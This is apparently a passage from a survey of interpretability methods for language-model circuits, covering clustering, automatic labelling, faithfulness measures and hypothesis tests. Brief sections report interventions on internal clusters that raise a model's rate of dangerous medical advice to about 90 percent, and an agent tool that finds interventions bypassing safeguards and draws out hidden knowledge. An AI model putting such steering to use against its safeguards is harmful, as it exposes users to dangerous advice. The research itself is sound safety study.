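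Finally, ADAG averages the similarity over all the prompts on which both neurons are in the circuit. If A and B also appear together on the Houston prompt, with a similarity of 0.91, their overall similarity is 0.80. If only A appears on the Oakland prompt, ADAG leaves that prompt out of the average. ADAG compares the lists only within a prompt, so prompts can differ in length and in their candidate answers.

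Averaging this way has two drawbacks. Two neurons that appear together on one prompt out of 2,000 can score the same as two that appear together on all of them, although one prompt is much weaker evidence. Two neurons that never appear together score zero, even if they do the same job on different prompts, as a neuron for Texas and a neuron for Ohio might.

ADAG then treats the neurons as a network in which similar neurons have strong links, and divides the network by spectral clustering. This technique uses the eigenvectors of a matrix of the links to give each neuron coordinates, so that strongly linked neurons end up close together. The k-means algorithm sorts the neurons by these coordinates into as many groups as the researcher chooses.

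With 64 clusters on a set of state-capital questions, no cluster contained a pair of neurons with entirely opposite effects on the output. Running k-means directly on the profiles produced clusters that varied far more in size, and 10.3 percent of the pairs within them were opposed in this way.

To label a cluster, ADAG averages its neurons' profiles and gives the result to a language model, which writes one description of the inputs and another of the outputs. A second model receives a description and the prompts, but not the profile, and predicts the profile's values. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. ADAG generates several candidate descriptions, keeps the best-scoring one of each kind, and has a third model condense the pair into a short name.

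Because every prompt uses the same clusters, the merged result is a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each cluster. A researcher can then check whether a cluster's contribution is related to anything else recorded about the prompts, such as whether the model answered correctly.

### Labels and interventions on state capitals

The team first tested the labels on eight supernodes people had already picked out for the Dallas question. A human expert and a language model described the same supernodes from the same information, and the second model scored both. For inputs, the expert's descriptions averaged 0.78 and the language model's 0.77. For outputs, the expert's averaged 0.65 and the language model's 0.81.

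The comparison favours the language model because its score for each supernode is the best of 20 attempts, selected using the same measure. Still, its input description for the "say Austin" supernode scored 0.44, against 0.67 for the expert's. The expert did worst on the outputs of the "state" supernode, scoring 0.48 against the model's 0.81.

They then ran the whole pipeline on the capitals questions and set clusters to zero one at a time. Llama 3.1 8B normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent on the Dallas question. For 22 of the 25 clusters in the published results, setting the cluster to zero changed this by less than 3 points. Two of the other three had large effects:

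- Without "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4 percent.
- Without "Dallas Texas", "Austin" fell to 52.7 percent and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 percent.

Both effects fit the labels and resemble what people had found by hand. But the automatic map seems to have put the city and the state in one cluster, "Dallas Texas", since none of the other 24 clusters has Dallas or Texas in its name. This is a problem because the step from city to state is what makes the question interesting. The human annotators had separate supernodes for the two.

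The attribution profiles probably explain why. Suppose "Dallas" activates a city neuron, which activates a state neuron, which promotes "Austin". Following the gradient all the way back shows that both neurons get their input entirely from the word "Dallas". Both also contribute to "Austin", the state neuron directly and the city neuron through it, so their profiles point in the same direction and have a similarity of 1. These profiles record only where a signal begins and ends, so two neurons on the same path can look identical. ADAG can take additional kinds of profile, so a researcher could add each neuron's layer or token position to separate the steps.

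Some interventions also don't have the effect that the cluster's label implies. The cluster "not[southern capitals]" is supposed to suppress southern capitals, so setting it to zero should make them more likely. On the Dallas question, the probability of "Austin" did rise, from 96.5 to 98.4 percent. But on a question whose answer is "Atlanta", the probability of that answer fell to 26.6 percent, from about 34 percent under interventions that had almost no effect, while "Georgia" became more likely. Setting "not[direct capital answers]" to zero lowered "Atlanta" further, to 15.9 percent. The labels may accurately summarize the average profile and still be wrong about a particular prompt.

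### Variants of a medical-advice prompt

The team's second study shows a use for a merged table. Other researchers had found a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about medicines. They had also written roughly 150 variants with similar meanings, and the rate of harmful answers ranged from 0 to 88.5 percent across the variants. Reading 150 graphs to find out why the rate varied would have taken about 300 hours.

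The ADAG team traced the circuit for every variant at the last token before the model's reply, sorted the neurons into 20 clusters, and compared each cluster's attribution with the rate of harmful answers. They then set the clusters to zero or doubled them on the original prompt and generated 50 replies each time, which another language model judged. Without any intervention, 28 percent of the replies were harmful. The published results cover five clusters:

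| What the label describes | Correlation with harmful answers | Harmful replies, cluster set to zero | Harmful replies, cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting to safety advice about pills | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| An emotive word in the prompt | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Deflecting to medication safety | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Framing unsafe advice about pills | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

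The first two correlations are strong. With 20 clusters and 150 independent prompts, chance would rarely produce a correlation above about 0.25. These prompts aren't independent, because they are all variants of one original, but that is unlikely to explain a correlation of 0.7. The effect of wording is harder to rule out. A variant without the emotive word can't activate the cluster that responds to it, so the correlation might reflect some other effect of removing the word. The interventions address this by changing the cluster without changing the prompt. For these two clusters, the results are consistent with both the correlation and the label.

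For the other three clusters, the correlations don't match the effects of setting the cluster to zero. Setting the cluster that deflects to medication safety to zero eliminated harmful answers, even though deflecting should prevent them and the cluster's negative correlation suggests that it does. Setting the cluster for unsafe advice to zero doubled harmful answers. These two changes are too large to be noise, but some of the smaller changes in the table could be, because with 50 replies each percentage has a standard error of up to 7 points.

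Setting a cluster to zero can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the label. Zeroing the first cluster made 21 percent of the replies incoherent. The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. The earlier researchers, who used a different judging model and different instructions, reported harmful answers to the original prompt only 5.5 percent of the time.

When the clusters were set to zero, the effect was in the predicted direction for two of the five, though all five would have looked like plausible findings from the labels and correlations alone. It therefore seems wise to treat an automatic label as a prediction about an intervention and to report how often such predictions succeed.

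### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo group transcoder features by testing them on new prompts. A feature active on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt might respond to that word or prepare the model to say something. To find out, they have a language model write four or five probe prompts about the same concepts, with a similar sentence structure. One feature from the Dallas graph was active on "is", "the" and "as" across these probes, each time just before the word "capital", so they labelled it "Say (capital)".

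Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles: it detects one word, detects a family of related words, represents a relationship, or promotes a word. For example, a feature counts as a detector of one word if its activation peaks on that word in at least 80 percent of the probes and on no other word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. A researcher who disagrees with a grouping can see which rule produced it, which isn't possible when a language model does the grouping.

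They tested the supernodes with swaps like the earlier one from Texas to California. Each swap suppressed the labelled features of a source city, its state and its capital, and amplified those of a target. It succeeded if the model then gave the target's answer. As a control, they swapped the same number of random features in each layer, drawn from outside the relevant supernodes. The full paper reports 44,596 interventions, while an abstract of the same work, Birardi and Paulo's *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, gives 45,596.

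| Type of question | Pairs of entities | Successful swaps, labelled features | Successful swaps, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labelled features did far better than random ones in every domain. They also beat a control that used the most influential features regardless of label. That control succeeded on 4.2 percent of the capitals pairs. So the labels carry information about what the features do, beyond how influential they are.

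The success rates are upper estimates because, for each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of swapping the city, state and capital, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the best result. They ran a similar search for the random control. Swapping all three was the best choice for only 15 percent of the capitals pairs. The results show that some combination of labelled features can usually redirect the answer, but a researcher who has to choose one combination in advance should expect a lower success rate.

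In three of the four domains, the random features used as a control suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they didn't replace it with the target answer. Counting only how often the original answer disappeared would therefore have made the random groups look better than the labelled ones in those domains.

The automatic supernodes could be compared with human-labeled ones only for Dallas. With Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, the automatic supernodes for Dallas succeeded for 40 sources and the human-labeled ones for 38. The source supernodes were automatic in both cases. The automatic grouping also covered much more of the graph, with 458 features in eight supernodes, compared with 21 features in five for the human grouping.

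Probe prompting labels one graph at a time, but each question has the same three slots (city, state and capital), so the labels can be used to match "Texas" in one graph with "California" in another, since both are the state. ADAG's similarity score can't match neurons that never appear together. Probe prompting requires the researcher to supply the slots, so it suits questions with a known structure. Birardi and Paulo found that their rules for function words did not carry over cleanly to French. Computing and grouping a graph takes 14 to 24 minutes on a modest GPU, so 2,000 graphs would take about 470 to 800 hours.

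### Direct annotation by a language model

The simplest method is to give a language model descriptions of the features and ask it to group them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* does this with GPT-5 mini. The model first groups the 50 most influential features, then assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges groups that mean the same thing. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585. For 2,000 graphs, the total would be roughly $100 at the smaller size and $1,200 at the larger.

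For 97 of the 100 capital questions, the pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country. A human check of the other three graphs showed that the pipeline had missed the relevant features in two and that the third had none. Suppressing or amplifying the groups changed the answers in the expected direction, as described earlier.

These results are good, but they give little evidence about false positives. The annotating model is given the prompt and the likeliest answers, and it has surely learned that Dallas is in Texas. It might therefore group loosely related features under "Texas" even when the model under study doesn't use that concept. One could check this by giving the annotator the Dallas prompt with features from an unrelated graph and counting how often it still reports a Texas group.

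The team also compared automatic and human groups on 15 graphs. Given a description of a group, another language model had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67 percent of the time for human groups and 81 to 83 percent for automatic groups of roughly similar size. This test favors the automatic groups because it measures whether the descriptions in a group are similar, and the pipeline forms groups by putting similar descriptions together. In a second test, the model had to pick out texts that activate features in the group, and both kinds of group scored about 82 percent.

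The annotator does not use each feature's layer, position or connections. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier research had found. It also labels each graph separately and in free text, so merging the results would require an extra step to match labels across graphs.

Automatic labels may be most useful for choosing which graphs to read. The team annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a stronger language model rate how interesting each graph was, read the top ten, and found two of them interesting. In one, the model being studied was completing "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text mentions no water, which suggests that the model was already preparing to name a river. A search like this can't show how common such planning is, because the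 team read only the ten highest-rated graphs.

### Agents, weights and network motifs

*Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, answers specific questions about a graph rather than describing the whole graph. It uses a team of language-model agents that follow edges through the graph to find out, for example, whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features. It matched or beat methods that don't use the graph on three tasks: detecting such features, drawing out knowledge that a model had been trained to hide, and finding interventions that bypass a model's safeguards. The agents investigate each graph separately, so answering a question about 2,000 prompts would require 2,000 investigations and a way to combine the answers.

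Labels can also come from the fixed weights between features. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces WeightLens, which looks for tokens and earlier features with exceptionally strong connections to a transcoder feature. It then runs the candidate tokens through the model and keeps those that activate the feature, because many strong weights are interference. A researcher can compute each label once and use it in every graph where the feature appears, though the method doesn't merge graphs. WeightLens works only for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, which rules out many of the more interesting ones.

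For features that depend on context, the same team's CircuitLens samples 100 inputs that activate the feature and records which earlier features and attention heads contributed on each. It groups the inputs by how much these sets of contributors overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, and describes each group separately. This is a form of merging, but only for one feature at a time. It could show, for example, that different features and heads activate a "say Austin" feature in questions about capitals than in texts about music festivals.

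Network motif analysis, which biologists developed to study networks of genes, counts small patterns of connections without using labels. One such pattern is the feedforward loop, in which A affects C both directly and through B. The Dallas graph contains one that runs through "Texas". The analyst compares the counts with those in randomly rewired graphs that have the same number of connections at each node.

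The resulting profile is a short list of numbers, so thousands of graphs are easy to compare without matching features. But the graphs aren't merged, and a loop of three punctuation features counts as much as the loop through Texas. Some results are true of any attribution graph. For example, none contains cycles, because information flows only forward through the layers. Motif counts could flag a graph with an unusual structure, but a person or another method would still have to explain it.

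Anthropic, which developed attribution graphs, has since moved towards other methods. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the company's interpretability team now puts less emphasis on fully decomposing models and more on safety work that could have an impact within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the company's newer tools, which translates a model's activations into text and trains a second model to reconstruct the activations from that text.

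### How many groups there should be

ADAG uses a hand-picked number of clusters, 64 for the capitals questions and 20 for the medical ones. This choice can change what the map appears to show. Giving each of the 50 states and its city separate clusters would take 100, so with only 64, some cities and states would have had to share a cluster even if their similarity scores could distinguish them.

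No single number of clusters clearly fits the data best. The silhouette score measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the next nearest one, on a scale from −1 to 1. ADAG's was 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64. Both are low, which suggests that the neurons form a continuum with few natural boundaries. In that case, whether "the model has a cluster for X" depends partly on where the algorithm happened to divide the neurons.

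The other methods also depend on choices like these. CircuitLens uses an algorithm that finds the number of groups automatically, but someone has to set how similar two inputs must be to count as neighbours. Birardi and Paulo adjusted their thresholds on pilot graphs and did not measure how much the thresholds affect the results. In direct annotation, a language model does the grouping, and the results depend on its instructions. Without the final merging step, the average number of groups rose from 8.3 to 11.1.

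A researcher can check which conclusions depend on the number of clusters by repeating the clustering with 32, 64, 128 and 256 clusters, and can also repeat it on resampled phrasings. Each run takes little time once the profiles exist. As with edges, the clusters that recur in most runs deserve the most confidence.

### Labels that fit only the battery

ADAG generates and scores its descriptions on the same battery of prompts, so a description can score well and still be too narrow. If every prompt asks for a capital, a cluster that makes the model name a city instead of a state would look the same as one that makes it name a capital. A cluster described as "capital city first token" might do either.

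The medical study seems to contain a case of this. The cluster labelled "urgent medication reminders" was concentrated on the last token before the reply, and the ADAG team suspects that it is involved in following instructions in general. Every prompt in the set was about medication, so the labelling model could not have inferred from the data that medication was irrelevant. A general role would also explain why setting the cluster to zero had the opposite effect to the one its correlation suggested.

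Labels based on general text, by contrast, describe what a feature usually responds to. This may not be its role in a particular prompt, as with the "capital" feature that turned out to be about finance.

Including unrelated prompts when writing and scoring the labels partly solves this problem. For the medical study, these could be urgent requests about cooking or travel and calm questions about medicines. If the cluster contributes just as much to a reply about a recipe, a label that mentions medication will lead to wrong predictions of the cluster's contributions and score lower than a broader label.

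## Testing the map on prompts it was not built from

A circuit, like a label, can fit the battery too closely, so the researcher runs the finished circuit on the states and phrasings held out earlier.

### The test procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Freeze the circuit, the measure of the output and the score that will count as a pass.
2. Run the full model on each held-out clean prompt and on its corrupted partner.
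3. Run the clean prompt again with only the circuit active, giving every other edge its value from the corrupted prompt.
4. Do the reverse, giving the circuit's edges their corrupted values and leaving the rest of the model alone.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random circuits that have the same number of edges.

Step 3 tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and step 4 tests whether it is necessary. Step 3 runs the clean prompt with corrupted values everywhere outside the circuit, which confines the signal to the circuit. A researcher could instead run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean values, but the restored signal can then travel through edges outside the circuit, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

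Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each of their 75 copying circuits on 225 held-out sequences. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80 percent of the full model's accuracy. Removing the circuit left no correct answers in 69 cases and one out of 225 in the other six. Every circuit also outperformed 100 random circuits. The results are strong, but the held-out sequences had the same layout as the ones used to find the circuits, so this test was easier than one with new phrasings would be.

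A circuit can also do well in step 3 and still be incomplete. To check for this, a researcher can disable the same components in the circuit and the model and compare the results. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the logits of names. On ordinary sentences, the simpler circuit matched the model about as well as the full one. But when they disabled the same heads in the simpler circuit and the model, the model kept much more of its logit difference, presumably because it still had its backup heads.

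### Calculating faithfulness

The usual summary of step 3 is faithfulness. Wu and colleagues define it for one prompt pair as

faithfulness = (circuit's output − corrupted output) / (clean output − corrupted output)

The clean and corrupted outputs come from the full model, and the circuit's output comes from step 3. Suppose the logit difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento" is 5 on the Dallas prompt and −5 on the Oakland prompt. The other figures in this table are also invented:

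| Run | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, Dallas prompt | 5 | 1 |
| Full model, Oakland prompt | −5 | 0 |
| Only the circuit active | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Circuit removed | −4 | 0.10 |
| Only a random circuit active | −4.8 | 0.02 |

The circuit's score is (3.5 + 5) / 10 = 0.85. Some researchers simply divide the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which gives 3.5 / 5 = 0.70 for the same circuit. The two formulas agree only if the corrupted prompt's logit difference is zero, for example because the prompt favours neither answer, or if the circuit matches the full model exactly. The score also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. The studies differed in choices such as which units they removed, what values they substituted and which token positions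 they changed.

The faithfulness score can also exceed 1. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit for the two-name task with a logit difference of 3.62, higher than that of the full GPT-2 model. (100 random circuits of the same size, drawn from the remaining heads, averaged −1.97.) A circuit can score higher than the model by leaving out components that reduce the logit difference, but this makes it a less accurate description of the model. Wu and colleagues therefore use unfaithfulness, the distance between the faithfulness score and 1, which treats 0.8 and 1.2 as equally bad.

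### Keeping edges that the circuit does not include

Suppose a circuit in GPT-2 small includes one edge from a head in the first layer. Edge-level evaluation keeps that edge and gives the head's other outgoing edges their corrupted values. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. A head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges (396 into later heads, 12 into MLP blocks and 1 into the logits), so source-level evaluation would add 408 edges that the researcher did not select.

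Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference using the edges shared by all five of their word-frequency conditions. In the largest model, source-level evaluation raised their accuracy by 85 percentage points, from about 12 to about 97 percent. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points.

The 85-point figure comes from a very incomplete set of edges. The full circuits for the largest model already averaged 88 percent at the edge level, so their scores had much less room to rise. The problem still matters because source-level evaluation can make a badly incomplete circuit look nearly perfect.

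The additional edges don't always raise the score, because some may push the model away from the right answer. On the two-name circuit, Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they removed edges than when they removed whole components. Testing whole components is reasonable if the claim is only that certain heads produce the behaviour, but a map of connections needs an edge-level test.

### Dividing by a near-zero effect

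Most of Wu and colleagues' circuits for individual agreement prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. For that prompt, a circuit of 31 edges scored 0.27, while some larger circuits scored around 80. Adding edges should make a circuit more like the model, so these scores are hard to interpret.

The cause is the same as for extreme effect scores: the denominator is close to zero when the full model's output barely changes between the clean and corrupted prompts. In this invented example, the effect is the clean or circuit output minus the corrupted output:

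| Prompt | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Unnormalised gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 10 |

The circuit is wrong by the same amount on both prompts, but its unfaithfulness is 100 times as high on prompt B. In Wu and colleagues' data, the unnormalised gap tended to be smaller on prompts with weak effects. They explain that relative errors are larger on these prompts because the contributions are spread more evenly across edges. A circuit with the same number of edges therefore leaves out a larger share of the effect than it would on a prompt with a strong effect, where a few important edges account for most of the effect.

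They conclude that the extreme scores are largely benign. That seems right about the size of the errors, but a small error can still change the answer when the model only slightly prefers one option. Researchers should therefore also report how often the circuit and the model give the same answer.

The same problem affects averages. The mean unfaithfulness in the example is 5.05, nearly all of it from prompt B. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects before dividing, which gives more weight to prompts with strong effects. However, this lets errors with opposite signs cancel. The circuit in the example is wrong on both prompts, but it gets a perfect score because its effects and the model's both total 10.1. Dividing the average size of the gap by the average effect avoids both problems and gives 1 / 5.05 = 0.20.

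### Prompts that the average hides

The two-name circuit comes close to GPT-2 small's average logit difference, but it could still differ greatly from the model on some prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for these worst cases in three published circuits. For each circuit, they paired every one of 1,000 clean prompts with every one of 1,000 corrupted prompts. They then measured the KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's for each of the million pairs.

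| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Next argument in Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

If the model is certain of one answer, a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of 0.6 percent, and a divergence of 14.64 means a probability of about 1 in 2.3 million. By this measure, the two-name circuit does poorly on average and far worse in its worst cases.

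The test was harsher than usual because a clean prompt and its corrupted partner could differ in the place and the object, not only in the names as in the original data set. For the documentation task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, which had an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt did not contain that word. This shows that edges outside the circuit can strongly affect the answer, but not that they usually do when the two prompts are closely matched.

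The worst pairs for the two-name circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active only in romantic contexts, but they haven't tested this directly. Their prompts used only eight objects, so other objects could also cause failures. For the later-year circuit, the model and the circuit agreed on the likeliest answer in all ten worst cases.

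The number of prompts tested limits what a researcher can say about worst cases. If 5 percent of all prompts have errors above some value, the chance that 59 independent prompts include none of them is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. A researcher who tests 59 independent prompts can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 95 percent of all prompts have errors no larger than the largest one observed. Making the same claim about 99 percent of prompts takes 299. The 120 pairs with new states and new phrasings are enough for the first claim but not the second, and because they use only three phrasings, they count as fewer than 120 independent prompts.

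For each group of held-out pairs, it makes sense to report:

- the median, 95th percentile and maximum of the unnormalised gap
- faithfulness for each phrasing, along with the full model's average effect
- the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give the same answer
- the ten worst prompts in full, since a pattern such as the romantic objects is easy to see but hard to detect from summary figures

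### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A faithfulness of 0.85 is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues introduced formal hypothesis testing for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), which proposed five tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which the researcher rejects if the data would be unlikely under that hypothesis.

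| Test | Null hypothesis | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit does better than the full model on 40 to 60 percent of prompts | Not rejected |
| Independence | Once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains are unrelated to the full model's scores | Not rejected |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge has more effect than removing an irrelevant edge over 90 percent of the time | Not rejected for any edge |
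| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90 percent of the time | Rejected |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90 percent of the time | Rejected |

The null hypothesis of the equivalence and independence tests is that the circuit is ideal. A poor circuit can therefore pass if there are too few prompts to reveal its faults, and a good but imperfect circuit will probably fail when tested on thousands of prompts. The equivalence test also counts only whether the circuit or the model did better on each prompt, so a circuit could pass by doing slightly better than the model on half of the prompts and much worse on the rest.

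The tests for sufficiency and partial necessity compare the candidate circuit with random circuits. Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by taking random walks through the model from the input tokens to the output, adding the edges on each path until the circuit reaches the chosen size. Bayat Makou and colleagues use a simpler method, drawing edges uniformly from the whole model, but some of those edges may not lie on any complete path to the output, which makes the random circuits easier to beat. With 100 random circuits, a candidate has to beat at least 96 to pass the sufficiency test at the 5 percent level.

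The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant edges, but nobody knows in advance which edges are irrelevant. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record how much the output changes. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the task, and compare the results with the effect of removing each of the circuit's own edges. They apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested.

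### Which published circuits passed

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from programs, so the right circuit was known. Two came from GPT-2 small, one from a four-layer model, and one from a two-layer model. The circuit from the two-layer model, called the induction circuit, continues a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
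|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Two names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The paper contradicts itself on whether the documentation circuit passed the minimality test. The main text counts it as a pass, but an appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits as passing. The appendix also reports that fewer than half of the documentation circuit's edges could be distinguished from irrelevant ones. The induction circuit's pass on independence also calls for some caution, because the data set had only 40 text sequences and the team did not measure how often the test misses a real dependence.

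None of the four circuits from trained models came close to passing the equivalence test. The two-name circuit did best, beating the full model on 24 percent of prompts, and the others did so on 3 to 10 percent. Two were also larger than necessary. The team could remove about half of the later-year circuit's edges and a fifth of the two-name circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

The circuits did much better when compared with random ones. Those from GPT-2 small were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges. This is less remarkable than it sounds. If 50 particular edges are all essential, a random 90 percent of edges will include all of them only about 0.5 percent of the time (0.9⁵⁰), so nearly every random circuit will fail despite its size.

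The results for necessity were harder to interpret. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But for both GPT-2 small circuits, replacing every edge's value with its value on the corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's edges. Replacing every edge produces the model's normal output on the corrupted prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit's edges mixes values from two prompts. The pattern disappeared when the team set edges to zero instead. The team concludes that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

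### Random circuits and random networks

Random circuits have since become a common baseline. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models represent whether something is alive, compares discovered circuits with random ones both when the circuit is kept and when it is removed. At the size where each discovered circuit first reached 85 percent faithfulness, it scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher than random circuits in four models of up to 4 billion parameters. Removing random circuits also did much less damage than removing the discovered ones.

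With gaps this large, beating the same number of random edges is an easy test. A harder test would use random circuits made of edges with fairly high effect scores, or a circuit found for a different task.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a different comparison, in which researchers apply the same method to a network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper cites similar false findings on untrained networks from several interpretability methods, including circuit discovery.

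Researchers can compare the circuit with a random circuit to see whether the chosen edges are better than other edges in the same model. They can also run the method on a random network to check whether it would find an equally convincing circuit in a model that had learned nothing. Randomising only some of the layers helps to show where a result comes from, and using a partly trained version of the model helps to show when it appeared in training.

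### Testing predictions about labelled features

A map of features makes claims about roles, so instead of freezing a list of edges, the researcher freezes the rule for labelling features and a prediction about what will happen when they change. In the capitals battery, the prediction could be:

*Replacing the state features with those from the partner prompt will change the answer to the partner state's capital on at least 60 percent of the 120 pairs with new states and new phrasings.*

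The researcher should choose the strength of the replacement on the discovery pairs and use it for every held-out pair, instead of searching for the best strength on each pair, as Birardi and Paulo did. The prediction also specifies the new answer, so a replacement that only removes the old answer doesn't count as a success.

Suppose the answer changes as predicted on 36 of the 120 pairs, or 30 percent. If the pairs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 22 to 38 percent. Even if they provided only as much information as 30 independent pairs, the upper end of the interval would be about 46 percent, so the prediction would have failed.

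A success would not settle what the features represent. Features that carry the state and features that merely promote the name of its capital could both pass. A second question can distinguish them, such as "The two-letter abbreviation of the state containing Dallas is":

| Features inserted into the Dallas prompt | Question | Answer if they carry the state | Answer if they only promote the capital |
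|---|---|---|---|
| From Oakland | Capital | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| From Houston | Capital | Austin | Austin |
| From Oakland | Abbreviation | CA | Not CA |

The abbreviation question is the most informative of the three because the two labels predict different answers. If the answer stays "TX" for most pairs of states, the researcher should drop the claim that these features carry the state in general.

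A failed prediction can also mean that the researcher intervened in the wrong place. Bayat Makou and colleagues' swaps of the residual stream worked well in late layers but never transferred the answer in the first three layers. A researcher should find a layer and position where the intervention works on the discovery pairs before interpreting a failure on new ones.

Researchers can also use a map to predict which prompts the model will get wrong. Wang and colleagues' circuit finds the right name partly by detecting which name is repeated, so repeating the right name too should lead the model to errors. They used this idea to write sentences that mislead GPT-2 small. As they acknowledge, someone could have found such simple sentences without knowing the circuit, so their success is only modest evidence for the map.

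## How selective reporting arises and what a battery does about it

A held-out test shows how well a published map works on new prompts, but not how many other maps, prompts or measures the researcher tried first. Selecting favourable results, or cherry-picking, needn't be dishonest. A researcher will naturally suspect a mistake and try another prompt when a graph is muddled, but not when it is clear.

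The opportunities start with the choice of topic and continue until publication. In the capitals example, they include:

| Choice | How a researcher could select |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Study state capitals because another topic gave no clear map |
| Prompt | Publish Dallas because its graph is easy to read |
| Corrupted prompt | Try several partner cities and keep the one with the largest effects |
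| Estimator | Use whichever gradient method finds the expected heads |
| Threshold | Keep 300 edges because the state step disappears at 200 |
| Graph | Show the three clearest graphs out of 2,000 |
| Label | Rename a group of features after seeing what an intervention does |
| Metric | Report the logit difference because the answer itself didn't change |

Two options at each of the eight points already allow 2⁸ = 256 different analyses, and a reader normally sees one.

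*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals et al., 2026) formally defines cherry-picking for counterfactual explanations, a different kind that tells people what would have changed a model's decision about them. An explanation is cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher under a criterion fixed independently of the results. In one of the paper's examples, a model rejects a woman's loan application. The explanation with the fewest changes is that the model would have accepted her if she were a man with a slightly higher income. A lender who wants to hide the role of gender could instead cite changes to her income, age and type of employment.

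That is cherry-picking if the criterion is the number of changes. But the lender could look at all the explanations and then claim to rank them by overall distance from the applicant. By that measure, the explanation that leaves out gender is slightly better (1.025 against 1.044). Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure may be unable to tell deliberate selection from ordinary variation, so they recommend fixed, reproducible procedures over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. The same seems true of circuits, where a researcher can just as easily choose a metric after seeing the results.

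### Clear graphs on a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each prompt has an independent 25 percent chance of success, then for ten prompts

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 0.94

A researcher who tries ten prompts will almost always have something to publish. The team says that its examples are successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Without that statement, a reader couldn't tell the method from one that works every time.

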